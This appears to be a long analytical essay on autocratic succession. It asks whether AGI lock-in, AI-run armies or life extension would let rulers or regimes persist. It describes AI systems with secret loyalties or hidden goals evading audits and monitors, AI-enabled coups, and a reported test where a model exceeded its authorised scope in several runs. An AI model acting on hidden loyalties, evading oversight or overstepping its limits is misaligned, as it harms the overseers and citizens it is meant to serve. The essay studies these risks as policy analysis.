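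Computers can also correct copying errors. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a record, and any given digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong in each copy. If the institution uses the digit that appears in most copies, it will be wrong about once in 100,000 times. This works as long as the errors are independent. A fire could destroy all five copies if they were in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world and replace any it lost.

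Someone then has to carry out the ruler's goals. Human officials want survival and status, among other things, so Finnveden and colleagues imagine AGI systems doing all the work the institution depends on. They think these systems would be easier to align than the ones companies now compete to build, because human-level ability would be enough and an institution without serious rivals could use slow, expensive methods.

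The systems would not need to share the ruler's goals exactly, either. If every human successor kept 80 percent of his predecessor's goals, only about 11 percent of the founder's goals would remain after ten successions. A machine that began with 80 percent of the founder's goals and never handed over power would still have 80 percent.

An AI that keeps learning about the world might gradually change its goals, a problem called value drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks. The institution could frequently reset most of its AI systems to a version it had already tested. For an important decision, it could brief several fresh copies of the original differently and have them vote. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and tools for examining a system's internal workings might directly reveal a change in its goals.

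Voting works well against random errors. If nine copies judge a case separately and each has a 10 percent chance of error, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases. But if a new argument sways all of them in the same way, voting doesn't help. Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could keep its systems away from such arguments, and at the extreme could halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether.

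The last step is to hold off everyone who doesn't share the goals. They assume the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and consider an extreme policy of assigning one AGI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost $300 to $15,000 a year per person. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

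Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and about preventing disruption solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. These claims concern what would be feasible and provide fairly little evidence about whether anyone is likely to do it.

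### From ten years to ten thousand

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that aligns an AGI with a constitution, puts it in charge of automated soldiers and police, and reloads the original version to check on later ones. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution meant.

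MacAskill's other example is Stalin. If Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself in the 1950s, copies of it could have filled every post in the Politburo, the army and the police. I doubt this would have been very stable. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would want sole power and would know how the others dealt with rivals. It would be safer to copy Stalin's plans for the country without his desire for personal power, if anyone could separate the two.

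A regime would not need a perfect system at the start. Leaders who could secure their power for 10 years might use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they had a 90 percent chance of getting through each period, they would have a 35 percent chance of getting through ten, which would total 10,230 years. If they had a 90 percent chance of surviving each decade instead, they would have practically no chance of lasting that long. So the idea depends on the yearly risk continuing to fall, which no regime has managed for more than a few centuries. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely long-lasting effects.

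In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He points out that it requires a power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere. He finds only one route to this remotely adequate, a sudden leap in AI ability that puts one system far ahead of all others, and he doubts this will happen. The 2025 essay replies that a single country could lock in its own goals and then hold its territory, if defence remained much easier than attack. It adds that countries could also sign treaties enforced by AGI systems.

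Hanson's objection matters more for an ordinary dictator than for a world government. The strongest protections against drift, such as using inefficient AI systems and avoiding new ideas, would hold a country back. A dictator who adopted them might preserve his goals perfectly but soon see neighbouring states overtake his own. If he kept up with them, his AI systems would have to keep learning, which would make their goals more likely to drift.

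### Would a ruler trust his machine?

A machine able to govern after a ruler's death might also be able to remove him while he was alive, which is the crown-prince problem again. An aligned system would be safe to make powerful because it would not try to take the throne, but it is difficult to know whether a system is aligned. If a ruler thinks a system has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, and a disloyal system would have an 80 percent chance of overthrowing him, then appointing it gives him a 4 percent chance of losing power to it. He might accept this risk if the system also protected him from his generals. If it did nothing for him until he died, a ruler who cared mainly about his own safety, as Tullock thought most did, would probably refuse.

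A ruler could try to keep the AI system powerless until his death. But the system would then need to detect that he had died or become incapacitated, probably by relying on the people around him. In Tunisia, Ben Ali chose the doctors who declared Bourguiba unfit. A minister could announce the ruler's death too early to gain the AI's support, or conceal it for as long as possible out of fear of the AI.

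Evidence from 2026 gives a ruler little reason to be confident that an AI would keep pursuing their goals after death. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* examines the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately turned on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

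Going too far with a task is different from betraying the person who set it, and a living ruler could notice the behaviour and correct it, as the testers could. After his death, the same behaviour might be much more harmful because he could not stop it. A system told to protect the revolution could decide that this required actions he would never have approved.

Goals that a system hides are harder to detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models, and rates the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment as low. It lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find than expected.

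Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of this report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither.

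Their reason for agreeing would not reassure a ruler, because a machine able to govern a country would have to be far more capable than these models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra also works with METR, so her opinion is not entirely independent.

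It would be especially hard to test how an AI system would respond to a ruler's death. Engineers could simulate the death many times, but a system with hidden goals might behave well until it had evidence of the death that no simulation could fake. Finnveden and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest extra supervision whenever a system meets a situation it could not have met in testing, along with tools that show whether it is trying to work out if it is being tested. They also expect better results from an institution willing to spend a great deal of time on the problem. That might help a world government, but a ruler of 80 could not wait several decades for a system he could trust.

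### What would he have wanted?

Even an AI that faithfully followed a dead ruler's orders would have to decide what they meant in situations he never foresaw. Hua's circle had this trouble with the Two Whatevers because Mao had contradicted himself. An AI would be better than a book of sayings, since people could ask it which remark matters more. But an AI trained on everything Mao said would still need to know which period of his life to imitate. In 1975 Mao admitted that the Cultural Revolution was partly wrong, which he is unlikely to have done in 1966.

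Reloading an original version avoids some kinds of drift, but the ruler might have changed his mind if he had lived, and a copy fixed on the day of his death can only guess how. If it keeps to the views he held then, it will enforce opinions he might have given up. But letting it guess freely could justify almost any policy as what he would have wanted.

Fresh copies also depend on their briefing. An AI judge that has been switched off for fifty years has no information about the war or famine it must rule on, so whoever prepares the summary can influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues would give different summaries to different copies and let some copies advise on how to brief the rest. This should catch clumsy manipulation, but it may not work if one ministry controls all the records used to write the summaries.

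They offer several signs that a system has drifted:

- its wishes plainly contradict the stored goals;
- a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of its reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule that was never supposed to be broken;
- its verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

These tests are useful for a machine with fairly clear principles. But many founders improvised and deliberately told different factions different things, so a machine whose verdicts depended on who had spoken to it last might imitate them quite faithfully.

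### Who speaks for the machine?

The AI versions of leaders made so far are much simpler than this. In January 2024, an AI version of M. Karunanidhi appeared on a large screen at a friend's book launch. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, had died in 2018. The AI version congratulated the author and praised the leadership of Karunanidhi's son, who was governing the state. The same month, a senior politician from Golkar, the party that had supported the Indonesian dictator Suharto, posted a video in which an AI version of Suharto, who had died 16 years earlier, asked people to vote for the party. In China, a research institute under the internet regulator has trained a chatbot on Xi Jinping's political thought, which can answer questions and draft reports.

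These programs can imitate a leader's face and voice or restate his published views, but none of them commands anyone. The people who made the two videos chose what the dead men would say. In that respect, the programs resemble Alexander's empty throne. They could also make it easier to govern in the name of a missing leader. For example, a convincing video of Iran's unseen leader would be harder to doubt than his written messages.

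A more capable system would still be vulnerable to the people who maintained it. They could retrain it, change its briefings, cut off its electricity, or leave it running and ignore it. Keeping copies in many places would protect it against destruction but might also help rivals. Two factions could each hold a copy, retrain it to favour themselves and insist that theirs was the original, much as Kublai and Ariq Böke each held a kurultai. A digital signature could prove which copy was genuine only if both sides accepted the same person's key.

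Finnveden and colleagues argue that a system able to defend itself needs no living protector. They divide internal rebellions into two kinds. In the first, the regime's essential supporters, such as soldiers, launch a coup or allow one to happen. This could no longer occur if machines aligned with the regime did the supporters' work. In the second, rebels win despite the supporters' opposition, which the regime could prevent with a large enough advantage in force. MacAskill adds that a regime might eventually design its own citizens, most of them AI systems, to approve of it, and would then hardly need to watch them.

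The reply is convincing once machines run everything, including the power stations and the factories that make their replacement parts. Until then, some people could still stop them. The ruler would also have to give up either some security or some control while he was alive. If he could switch the system off, so could someone who stole his codes or coerced him. If nobody could switch it off, he couldn't correct it when it misunderstood him.

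The ruler would also have to complete the switch to AI before he died, with help from the commanders and engineers it would replace. Knowing this, they would have good reason to act against him while the soldiers were still human.

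## Would control of AI systems settle a succession or sharpen it?

Suppose a ruler has handed most of the work of his soldiers, police and officials to AI systems, and then he dies. What happens over the next few days depends largely on whose orders the engineers built those systems to follow.

The main study of how AI could change a fight for power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It is about seizing power, so applying it to successions is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because anyone who wants a dead ruler's place also needs armed forces to obey him. It describes three mechanisms:

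- An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader, who would not have to earn that loyalty or keep it.
- AI systems could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

### Four designs

| Systems loyal to | Who can give orders | Who can dispute this | What a loser can still do |
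| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler himself | The heir he named, or anyone who can pass for him | Anyone with evidence that he changed his mind | Win over the engineers, or cut the power |
| His office | Whoever the official record names as its holder | Courts, and the officials who keep the record | Go to court, or get the record changed |
| A written rule or a council | Whoever the rule names, or a majority of the council | Council members and whoever interprets the rule | Win over members, or keep them away |
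| Their builder, secretly | The heir, until the builder intervenes | Nobody, until the systems disobey | Switch the systems off |

AI systems that accept orders only from the ruler have no commander after his death unless he has authorized a successor. That successor could control the army within minutes. Without one, the ruler's staff can hide his death and send orders from his devices.

The crown-prince problem gets worse if AI systems start obeying the heir as soon as the ruler dies. An ordinary heir who murders the ruler still has to win over the generals, but this heir would immediately control the systems that would investigate the murder. The ruler could order them to reject an heir who killed him, but a rival could then frame an innocent heir and take the throne.

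AI systems built to obey whoever holds an office need a way to identify that person, such as a signed certificate or an entry in a register. In 1987 Ben Ali needed both a medical report and troops around the palace. If the troops had been automated and built this way, the report alone might have given him control of them. The same design could also help a constitutional heir who lacks support. The chairman of Uzbekistan's Senate had the legal right to succeed Karimov in 2016 but no following, and an automated army that obeyed the president would have given him one.

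The difficulty comes when two people claim the office. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so they sometimes obey illegal orders. After a disputed succession, they might also have to choose between two heads of state. Governments already face a similar problem with nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* mentions a long history of debate about who decides whether to use them if the president dies or becomes incapacitated.

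Forethought finds a danger in each of three ways AI systems might interpret unclear rules. If they follow what the writer of a rule meant, that person gains too much power, because he may have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. If they rely on their own reading, someone may find a loophole. If they defer to a committee, the committee can stage a coup. Today, a supreme court that baselessly claimed a president's powers would probably get no help from the army, but an AI army built to defer to the court would have to support it.

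The vote for Mojtaba Khamenei in March 2026 would have been a hard case for such a system. Larijani's allies argued that the constitution required members to vote in person, but Israel was bombing the places where they might have met. A system that applied this reading strictly would have rejected the result, while one that allowed for the war might have accepted it. Engineers could let people overrule the system. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes that a machine able to refuse commands would also have a chain of command for overriding its refusals, but contenders would then fight for control of the override.

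If the AI systems are secretly loyal to their builder, the first days of the succession may look orderly, because the systems will carry out the heir's orders until the builder wants something different. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes loyalties that depend on a narrow trigger from those in which the model judges for itself when to act. News of the ruler's death would be an obvious trigger. The builder might also stay hidden and influence the heir through the systems' advice.

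Simple forms of secretly loyal AI already exist. Kwon and colleagues write in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can train secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss them. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. These examples are far from an army that secretly obeys one person. Kwon and colleagues think the threat is manageable, partly because a secret loyalty has to serve someone in particular, which gives investigators something definite to look for.

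Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent developers and fitting autonomous weapons with a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI working properly. An heir who discovered that the AI was secretly loyal to someone else could use the switch to stop a coup, but this would also leave him without an army.

### How AI might settle a succession

An automatic handover would shorten the period in which rivals can organise, but it requires a named heir, and most autocrats do not have one. A ruler might be more willing to name one if the system kept the name secret until he died, because officials could not rally behind an unknown heir. China's Qing emperors tried something similar by sealing the heir's name in a box, but they needed people to honour the choice, whereas an automated army could enforce it. However, the heir would have had no chance to prepare, and any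 engineer who could read the system's memory could sell the name.

Automation would also remove guards whom a contender could bribe. War Room (2024), a US Army War College publication, notes that totalitarian regimes have a reason to automate because human soldiers may one day challenge them. But a contender could still bribe the technicians who maintain the drones that replace the guards, and a few technicians would cost much less than the whole Praetorian Guard. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) adds that AI models inside government agencies can pose the same kind of risk as disloyal staff, and that security policies have not adapted.

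Guards who are able to refuse orders can block bad ones as well as good ones. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. An army loyal to one person might have carried out those orders.

AI could expose plots by reading far more messages than any secret police force could. Forethought's policy paper also argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and automatically leave records. But this helps only those who control the monitoring, as Chun Doo-hwan did in 1979.

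AI systems may also do more than people can check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. A government that relied on AI monitors in the same way could miss a plot if the monitors were secretly loyal to the plotters.

AI could enforce bargains between rivals. Suppose two contenders each value the ruler's office at 100, and a war between them would destroy 30 of that. If they are equally strong, fighting is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35 to each. They would both do better to share power and take 50 each, but without enforcement, whoever holds the office could later take the other's half, so the other contender fights instead of agreeing to share.

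*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people with conflicting goals could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, and give them enough military power to enforce it. If the man without the office thinks these systems have an 80 percent chance of protecting his share, the deal is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to him, and he accepts it. He would accept it as long as he thought the chance was above 70 percent. Möngke's written promise to leave the throne in Ögedei's line would have been much more credible if systems like these could have enforced it.

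It would be hard to get both men to trust the enforcer. A credible rumour that one of them had paid the engineers could push the other's estimate below 70 percent and start the war. They would probably also need to build the system before the ruler died, and he might well regard an agreement about what happens after his death as a conspiracy. If he approved of the agreement and supervised the work, each rival would have to wonder what the ruler had added to the system.

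### How AI might make it worse

After Alexander died, his generals could each take a province. If a single system commands the whole army, the losing contenders may get nothing, so each has more reason to take greater risks to win. But control of an automated army can be divided. Forethought suggests preventing coups by having different autonomous weapons report to different officers, or by requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of them.

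Each arrangement creates a danger when the ruler dies. Dividing the weapons among officers protects him while he lives but leaves rivals with separate armies after his death. If orders instead need approval from three of five officials, no official has his own army, but one who wants the throne needs only two allies. If the system lets that official appoint replacements, he could instead arrest two colleagues and fill their places with his own people.

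A loser without an army has nothing to bargain with. In Egorov and Sonin's model, winners may spare their rivals because they could later lose power themselves. A ruler whose AI soldiers cannot desert has less reason to fear losing power, so contenders who expect no mercy may fight harder at the start. But a secure ruler gains little by killing a helpless rival, which is partly why Malenkov survived. A winner who suspected that his AI systems were secretly loyal to the loser would probably be less generous.

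Forethought warns that someone who takes power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with AI. A commander who foresees this has little reason to support any contender, since none can convincingly promise him a job. He might stay out of the fight or join other commanders in opposing automation altogether.

The speed of AI systems also favours whoever moves first. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene. In 1957 Khrushchev's supporters had several days to bring Central Committee members to Moscow. An opponent with automated police might have detained most of them before they set out.

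The first contender to act might not need to control many AI systems. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other troops stayed out, and Davidson argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the same could be true of AI systems. If 10 percent were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would be enough. Inaction, even when intended as caution, helps whoever is willing to act. A contender with exclusive access to the best hacking tools could also gain a majority by disabling some military systems and taking over others.

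A designer could slow the struggle by making the systems refuse a new commander's orders to use force at home for, say, three days. Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter rule that fully autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. Either rule would give the slower side time to object, but it would leave the outcome to any remaining human troops, and a contender who had hacked the systems could ignore it.

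### Technicians as kingmakers

Engineers with access to an army's AI systems might be able to change whom the army obeys without anyone noticing, whereas the Praetorians had to carry Claudius to their camp and persuade the rest of Rome to accept him. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes insiders as having legitimate access, knowledge of the system and a direct route to its training infrastructure and data. They could choose a ruler without wanting to govern, as guards have often done.

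It is uncertain how many such people there would be. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A few senior people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. If this continues, a handful of executives could have the influence that hundreds of engineers once shared. But they could also be approving work they no longer understand, which would make their influence mostly nominal.

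Governments can partly protect themselves. Forethought recommends dividing the development of a model between teams and having several people review all the code. Engineers can also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places to detect later tampering, although this cannot reveal a loyalty that somebody introduced during training.

A state can also try to coerce the company that builds its AI. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a security risk. In August 2026 a district judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for "arrogance", according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds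 Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that an appeals court upheld the label a month later, with one judge dissenting.

An opinion article in Firstpost argues that companies with scarce models and talent have the advantage in the short run, while states have it in the long run because they can use the law. Contenders often settle a succession within days, which favours the companies. The Pentagon dispute was easier in one respect, because everyone knew who the president was. If two rivals each claimed the presidency and ordered a company to hand over control of the army's AI, the company would have to decide which of them spoke for the state.

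### What history can still tell us

No ruler with a largely automated army has died yet, so no succession has tested these arguments. But armed forces have started using AI. Forethought notes that Claude reportedly had a role in the US raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting against Iran. It adds that only a Defense Department directive governs American autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time.

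Several causes of past struggles would remain even with a fully automated army. Contenders would still mistrust one another, and people close to the ruler could hide his death. The losers of an election could reject it as invalid, as losers did with the Mongol kurultais. Foreign governments could back a claimant or attack during the confusion.

The evidence that regimes usually survive a ruler's death would be much less useful if AI systems did officials' jobs. Frantz's explanation depends on officials rallying around one successor to keep their jobs. With AI systems doing the work, few people would have that reason to rally, and those who did would have little power to help. The regime might last because its systems kept running, but we could not estimate how likely that was from the record of 79 human successions.

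A ruler may well die with his army only partly automated. Human soldiers could still desert, refuse orders or sell their support, so past successions would be a better guide than if the army were fully automated. But human commanders would also know that the winner might finish automating the army and replace them, which would give them a reason to oppose whichever contender controlled the machines.

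## Would much longer lives remove the need for successors?

An autocrat whom nobody can overthrow still dies eventually, unless medicine can stop him from ageing. *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), cites Caplan's estimate that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. The guest, Anders Sandberg, who studied future technologies at Oxford, disagreed. He had used data on past leaders to model a world in which autocrats do not age, and found that they would stay in power only about four years longer than the current average of about 12 years.

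Caplan's 80 percent chance of Stalin lasting from 1953 to 2018 implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.34 percent. An average reign of 16 years implies a constant yearly risk of just over 6 percent, which would give him a 1.5 percent chance. Stalin was far more secure than most autocrats, so his real chance would have been better than that, but he would have had to be almost twenty times safer than average for Caplan's figure to be right.

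### How Sandberg got four years

Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, which multiplies a baseline hazard that varies with time in office by a factor for each characteristic of the ruler, including his age. After estimating how much an extra year of age raises the hazard, a researcher can hold age fixed and calculate how long rulers would last.

According to Sandberg, an autocrat's risk of losing power is high when he first takes it, because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, stays fairly low, then slowly rises, partly because he is ageing. Stopping ageing would remove only part of that late rise. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most lose power to the people around them.

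Sandberg described this as a little model he had been playing around with, and he does not seem to have published it, so it is hard to know which leaders he included or how uncertain the four years are. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) provide the closest published evidence in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, which covers 1,473 leaders of democracies and autocracies. They consider Cox models unsuitable for comparing the two, because these models assume that the hazard follows the same course over time in both. But an autocrat's risk of removal falls steeply after his first years, while a democratic leader's stays roughly level. Still, they got similar results about leaders' health when they tried a Cox model, so the choice of method may not have misled Sandberg much.

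They also find that ageing endangers a ruler even if it does not kill him. Getting ten years older raises the risk of a coup or revolt by about 60 percent, and the risk of dying in office by about 120 percent. If these effects compound, a ruler of 80 is about four times as likely to lose power in a coup or revolt as he was at 50, and more than ten times as likely to die in office.

Their explanation is that a dying ruler cannot keep paying his supporters. Suppose a minister is sure of his job while the ruler lives, but has only a 10 percent chance of keeping it under anyone else. Let h be the ruler's chance of living through the next period. A loyal minister keeps his job with probability h + (1 − h) × 0.1, and a minister who joins a successful rival keeps it with probability 0.1. Loyalty therefore improves his chances by 0.9 × h, which is 0.88 if the ruler has a 98 percent chance of surviving,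 but only 0.45 if the ruler has a 50 percent chance. A ruler who never aged could keep offering the larger advantage indefinitely.

### The rare ruler who lasts

In *Against immortality?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt worries that an immortal dictator could conquer the world and rule it forever. When a reader pointed him to Sandberg's estimate, he replied that he found it only somewhat reassuring, because he cared about the few dictators who would last longest, not the average. He doubted that the data would be rich enough to show whether, say, 2 percent of dictators could work out how to hold a country for more than 1,000 years.

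Suppose 2 percent of ageless autocrats rule for 1,000 years and the others for 12. The average reign is then 0.98 × 12 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 32 years, twice what Sandberg found. So if Cotton-Barratt's guess is right, Sandberg's average must be badly wrong too. A country whose rulers followed these odds would spend 63 percent of its time under rulers who last 1,000 years.

How much a ruler gains from not ageing depends on his other risks. The table compares a ruler who will die of old age after 30 years, if nobody removes him first, with one who never ages or dies naturally. Both face the same risk of removal every year.

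| Yearly risk of removal | Average reign if old age kills him after 30 years | Average reign if he never ages | Chance of ruling for a century if he never ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 11.5 years | 12.5 years | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 4% | 17.7 years | 25 years | 1.7% |
| 2% | 22.7 years | 50 years | 13% |
| 1% | 26.0 years | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 29.6 years | 1,000 years | 90% |

At an annual risk of 8 percent, close to what Sandberg's base of 12 years implies, not ageing gives the ruler one more year in power, compared with 74 more at 1 percent. Life extension would therefore matter most to rulers who had already made themselves very hard to overthrow, perhaps by replacing human guards with AI systems.

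The risk of removal also tends to fall during a reign, which makes very long reigns more likely than they would be under a constant risk. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimates imply that, in the regimes where rulers depend on the fewest supporters, the yearly risk after nine years is about a third of the risk after one. If ageless rulers lasted 16 years on average, about 1 in 640 would rule for a century under a constant risk, but about 1 in 35 would if the risk kept falling at this rate. The second figure is probably too high, because the risk of coups and revolts in these regimes hardly falls over time. Few real reigns are long enough to test the pattern.

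Even on that generous assumption, only about 1 in 100,000 rulers would stay in power for 1,000 years. Cotton-Barratt's 2 percent figure can therefore be right only if some rulers become far safer than any in the past, in a way that past data could not reveal.

One commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post argued that scientists and other talented people would live longer too, and would greatly outnumber the dictators. Cotton-Barratt answered that a dictator could attack exactly the people he saw as threats. Another commenter expected treatments to add perhaps a year of life at a time, which would let societies adjust. Cotton-Barratt would happily raise life expectancy by 10 or 50 percent, and hesitates only at something like a hundredfold increase. Sandberg proposes term limits for people who hold jobs too long, but an autocrat strong enough to rule for a century could presumably ignore them.

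### Would an heir still wait?

A son has usually been a safe heir because he can expect to outlive his father. Suppose the father stops ageing and has only a 0.5 percent chance each year of dying from an accident or disease. A son who can wait 40 years has an 18 percent chance of seeing him die. If the son has a 90 percent chance of still being the heir then, his chance of inheriting is about 16 percent. With the payoffs used earlier for Tullock's argument, he would do better to attempt a coup than to wait, even if the coup had only a 50 percent chance of success.

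If the son gets the same treatment, he and his father are equally likely to die first, so his chance of inheriting is 45 percent, no better than that of a minister of the ruler's own age. The first death would also come after about 100 years on average, and the son may not place much value on a throne that far away. But if the father controlled the supply, he could threaten to cut off a disloyal son.

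If rulers did not age, opponents outside the government might also be less willing to wait for them to die. *Alternation through Death* (2018), a study of 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, found that violent rebellion was less likely in dictatorships when the dictator was older. The leader's age made no such difference in democracies. Its proposed explanation is that rebels facing an old dictator can wait for him to die, much as a democratic opposition waits for the next election.

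This can be reconciled with the finding that older rulers are more likely to lose power in coups and revolts, because a rebellion can start without succeeding, and because insiders and outsiders want different things. A minister who expects to lose his job when the ruler dies has a reason to act before then, while a rebel who expects an opening at the ruler's death has a reason to wait. An ageless ruler might therefore face more rebellions but have more loyal officials to put them down.

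### Autocrats are already getting older

Ordinary medicine has already lengthened rulers' lives. In his 2025 conference paper *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He tests three explanations: dictators live longer, they have become better at keeping power, and they are older when they take it. The first two fit the evidence better. Democratic leaders also benefited from better medicine, but elections kept replacing them.

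Pew Research Center figures quoted in The Spectator's *How many countries are led by an octogenarian?* show a similar gap. In 2023 the median leader was 69 in countries classed as "not free" and 58 in "free" ones. But democracies have old leaders too. Ritchie (2026), in *One in ten people are older than 65*, calculates that three in four people live in a country whose leader is over 65, and Brazil and the United States have presidents over 80.

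Nyrup links older dictators to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, which covers 1875 to 2002, also found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. But it found the reverse in personalist regimes, the type most like a founding ruler's.

The effect of longer lives on economic growth would depend on why older dictators do worse. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau argue in *No Country for Old Men* that a dictator who expects to lose power or die soon has less reason to think about the economy's future, and they find support for this in data on dictators from 116 countries. If they are right, longer lives could improve growth, because a ruler who expected another fifty years would have more to gain from investment. If older rulers do worse because their judgement declines,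 longer lives would help only if treatment also preserved their minds.

### Living longer without governing better

A treatment that kept a ruler's heart and kidneys working but did nothing for his brain could prolong the time others governed in his name. Extra years of frailty would have given the relatives and ministers around Bourguiba or Mugabe more time to fight over access to him.

It is less clear that insiders would remove a ruler just because he had become less capable. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that a leader who will die of a chronic illness within the year faces nearly four times a healthy leader's risk of domestic removal. They considered whether sick leaders were removed for governing badly, but found that economic growth rose as chronically ill leaders neared death. They conclude that supporters desert a ruler because they expect him to die.

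If so, a confused ruler whose doctors could keep him alive for thirty years might be quite safe, and his ministers might even prefer him that way. But the result is weak evidence that a ruler's mental decline does not matter, because growth is a poor measure of one person's competence, particularly if others have quietly taken over his work. It also conflicts with Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's finding that growth falls as a dictator has less time left.

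### What Putin and Xi discussed

In September 2025 a broadcast from Beijing accidentally picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about the possibility of living to 150. Putin said that biotechnology would allow people to keep transplanting organs and "even achieve immortality", according to Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026). *Putin's Musings on Immortality Highlight His Glaring Succession Dilemma* (Benson, 2025) connected the remarks to Putin's lack of an obvious successor.

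Russia has a state programme to extend life. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a close friend of Putin who heads the Kurchatov Institute, may have been one of the main people behind it. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that the programme came from "an obsession amplified by lobbying". The institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys and is helping to build a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. Its scientists are examining the brains, blood vessels and other organs of animals aged 18 to over 30. Hougaard (2026), in *Vilde meldinger*, reports that Russia is also working on a gene therapy to slow cell ageing, and Globes' Hebrew edition of a Wall Street Journal article (2026) lists miniature pigs and organ printing among the programme's interests.

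The programme's size is uncertain. Hougaard gives its budget as two trillion roubles, and Globes as $26 billion. But according to 15min's *192 mln. eurų*, the government's 2027 to 2029 budget sets aside only about 18 billion roubles (€192 million) for the national project on new health technologies, less than 1 percent of the two trillion. The larger figure may include other health spending or earlier years, and it would be unwise to treat it as money for anti-ageing research.

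Scientists still have no convincing evidence that medicine can greatly extend human life (Bozrova, 2026, *From snake oil to biohacking*). In March 2026 the American research agency ARPA-H committed $144 million to testing drugs that might slow ageing and to finding biomarkers, measurable signs of how fast a person is ageing. Good biomarkers would let researchers judge a drug without waiting decades to see who died. The private company Altos Labs has raised $3 billion. Bozrova finds that the most advanced treatments on sale, which only the very rich can afford, are almost always quackery.

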